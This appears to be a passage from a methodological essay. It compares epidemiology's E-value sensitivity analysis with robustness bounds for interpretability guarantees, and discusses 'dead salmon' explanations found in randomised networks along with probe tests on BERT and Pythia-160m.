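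Researchers may also report E-values selectively. The E-values for confidence limits in Blum and colleagues' sample were somewhat larger than those in a study that calculated them for whole fields, including papers that had not reported them. This difference would be expected if researchers report an E-value only when it is large. To address this, VanderWeele and Mathur propose that journals require some sensitivity analysis in every observational study that aims to show causation.

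Finally, they say the E-value is most useful when there is one known unmeasured confounder, or when the analysis includes every known confounder and the worry is about an unknown one. If three or four important confounders are known but unmeasured, they think the researchers probably have the wrong data for the question.

The argument about silence still holds despite the criticism, but it supports sensitivity analysis in general more than the E-value. The case of a single known confounder also holds, and Sjölander and Greenland agree that a large E-value may then be enough for researchers to move on. The difference between 1.49 and 1.28 is weak support because it corresponds to confidence limits of about 1.12 and 1.05, and nobody reported a statistical test of it.

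The advice to give up on data with several missing confounders looks too strict. In the Swedish records, nine could be missing with almost no bias, as long as the five most influential were measured. VanderWeele and colleagues had suggested handling several hidden factors by imagining their values grouped into broad categories that would still remove nearly all the bias. This grouping would make the links much smaller, but Sjölander and Greenland doubt that a practitioner could guess how strong the links are to categories of variables that nobody has measured.

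The formula produces a number without requiring any of the context that its developers consider essential, and most of the papers left that context out. So the reply that people misused a sound tool is only partly convincing.

### The same failures in interpretability

The first of these problems would apply fully to a breakdown value for κ/α. If the required precision is 0.9 and the completeness error is 5%, the breakdown value is 0.05 divided by the soundness error. Two teams with the same scores would therefore report the same figure, even if one worked with short messages of similar length and the other with keyword-stuffed web pages, where there is much more reason to fear a large κ.

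The figure can even improve as the test gets worse. In the earlier example, Morgana finds only a quarter of the boat features on islands. This lowers the soundness error and α together, so the guarantee is no safer than if she found them all, yet the reported breakdown value rises from 1.25 to 5.

A more basic danger is that the analyst varies one assumption while another fails. E-values deal only with confounding. Trinquart and Galea (2019) defend their use in *Two Authors Reply* but concede that other biases, such as reporting bias, also affect how to interpret a study. For Merlin's features, the obvious omission is a change in the population.

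Suppose there are 784 boat features. In the test population, 95% of boats contain exactly one of them and no island contains any, and island features follow the same pattern. The soundness error is zero, so the theorem guarantees a precision of 0.95 for any κ/α, leaving sampling error aside. If 1% of the pictures in each class are then replaced with pictures that contain all 784 features of the other class, the dataset becomes almost the same as the earlier one with 784 kinds of fish, and the precision of each boat feature drops to about 0.11. The original guarantee was correct and looked robust, but it applied only to the original population. The rule that a total variation of δ moves an average score by at most δ does not limit this drop, because the new pictures also change the precision of features in the pictures that stayed the same.

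People also tend to drop conditions when they repeat a result. "Average precision is at least 0.9 if κ is below 3.6" can easily become "precision is guaranteed to be at least 0.9", and then "the explanations are 90% reliable". The second version drops the assumption. The third also changes the estimand, because it suggests that any single explanation can be trusted to that degree. People did something similar with the threshold of 1.25 in the cannabis study, giving it a meaning that its developers never did. Readers can misread "certified" in the same way if a circuit's certificate covers edits to a set of examples and they assume that it covers accuracy.

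A researcher can also mislead by omission. In the reporting template, the breakdown value was 3.6 and the no-assumption bound was 0.03. A team that deleted the bound would make its report look more impressive without stating anything false. Readers can't detect the omission from the report, which is a good reason to apply VanderWeele and Mathur's remedy here too and require every team to report the same entries, whatever its results.

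### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Everything so far assumes that the explanation is worth testing for robustness. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix.

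The paper uses "dead salmon" for cases where researchers run a complete method on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. It collects many from earlier work. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drove a network's decision can look plausible even after its weights have been randomised. Sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained language models. Searches for circuits and for matching algorithms also succeed on random networks.

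The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and see whether the real one does better. If $B$ is the number of copies, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B+1}.$$

If three of 100 random copies match the real network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches the real network.

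The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's internal activity. The first test used BERT, an early language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. A probe on any layer could tell positive reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the 100 randomised copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. This is probably because a random network still gives different words different activity, so a probe can learn for itself that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

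In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A third test checked whether the small model Pythia-160m represents where places are. The vectors that enter its first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Randomised layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained layers ended clearly above that. So the trained layers add something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

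Instead of using a random copy, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained version of the model, and each comparison measures something different. In the Pythia test, for example, the random copies kept the trained input vectors, so the comparison shows what the later layers contribute rather than what the whole model has learned.

The paper's claim that no dead salmons can remain after a test against fully randomised networks is too strong. A test at the 5% level lets through up to one random network in 20. Testing BERT's 12 layers separately also requires a correction for multiple tests, which the salmon study lacked.

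### A robust answer to the wrong question

A sensitivity analysis can make a spurious finding look more convincing if it tests the wrong claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe is 80% accurate on a balanced yes-or-no task and a probe on a randomised network is 78% accurate. The claim that the first probe beats guessing has a breakdown value of 0.30, meaning that it survives any shift in the data with a total variation below 0.30. But the claim of interest is that training put the concept in the network, and that claim rests on the difference of two percentage points between the probes. On a single input, this difference can range from +1 to −1, so a shift with a total variation of only 0.01 could erase the two-point advantage.

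Certificates for circuits can also give false assurance. If an untrained network gives nearly the same output for every image, a circuit that always produces that output will closely match the network, and verification software could prove this over a wide region of inputs. The proof would be valid even though the network has no meaningful behavior for the circuit to explain.

Comparing a circuit with random networks would not catch every such mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny model in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right output for both inputs, so its error stays at zero however common each input becomes. But switching off A would not stop the behaviour, because B would keep it going. The fault shows up only when researchers intervene on single nodes.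 If they force B to 1, the model always outputs 1, but the circuit containing only A still copies the input. When such interventions are included, only the circuit containing both nodes matches the model in every case.

The Merlin-Arthur guarantee is better protected because it depends on scores, and an untrained Arthur would probably score badly. Morgana could exploit his arbitrary reactions about as easily as Merlin could, so the soundness error would be high. But a high breakdown value shows only that the selected features are informative about the class. If every photograph of a boat has the same photographer's watermark, Merlin can send the watermark with a precision of 1, and no value of κ/α will show that Arthur has learned nothing about boats.

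### What it costs to report nothing

Despite these problems, leaving out the sensitivity analysis is no safer. A team that reports a guaranteed precision of 0.94 from the invented scores, without mentioning κ or α, has set κ/α to 1. That is the most favourable value anyone would normally assume, and readers can't see that the team chose it. If the report includes the bound, a sceptic who thinks the data could be crowded enough for a κ/α of 20 can calculate that the guarantee drops to 0.78 and ask the team why 20 is implausible.

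Evidence from epidemiology doesn't settle whether reporting a robustness figure misleads readers more than omitting one. In 44 of the 69 matched papers that used E-values, the authors concluded that confounding was unlikely to affect their results. Blum and colleagues worry that easy calculation makes poor handling of confounding worse, but they counted what authors wrote and didn't test what readers believed. Still, readers can challenge an explicit claim that confounding is unlikely, and most of the comparison papers gave them no such claim to examine.

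Reporting only a breakdown value is slightly better than reporting nothing, but it can do harm if it ends the discussion. The template's entry for a plausible range guards against this, provided that researchers may write "unknown" when they have no basis for one. Most teams today would have to write "unknown" for κ/α in ordinary photographs. If reviewers treated that entry as a flaw in the paper, researchers would soon learn to invent a range.
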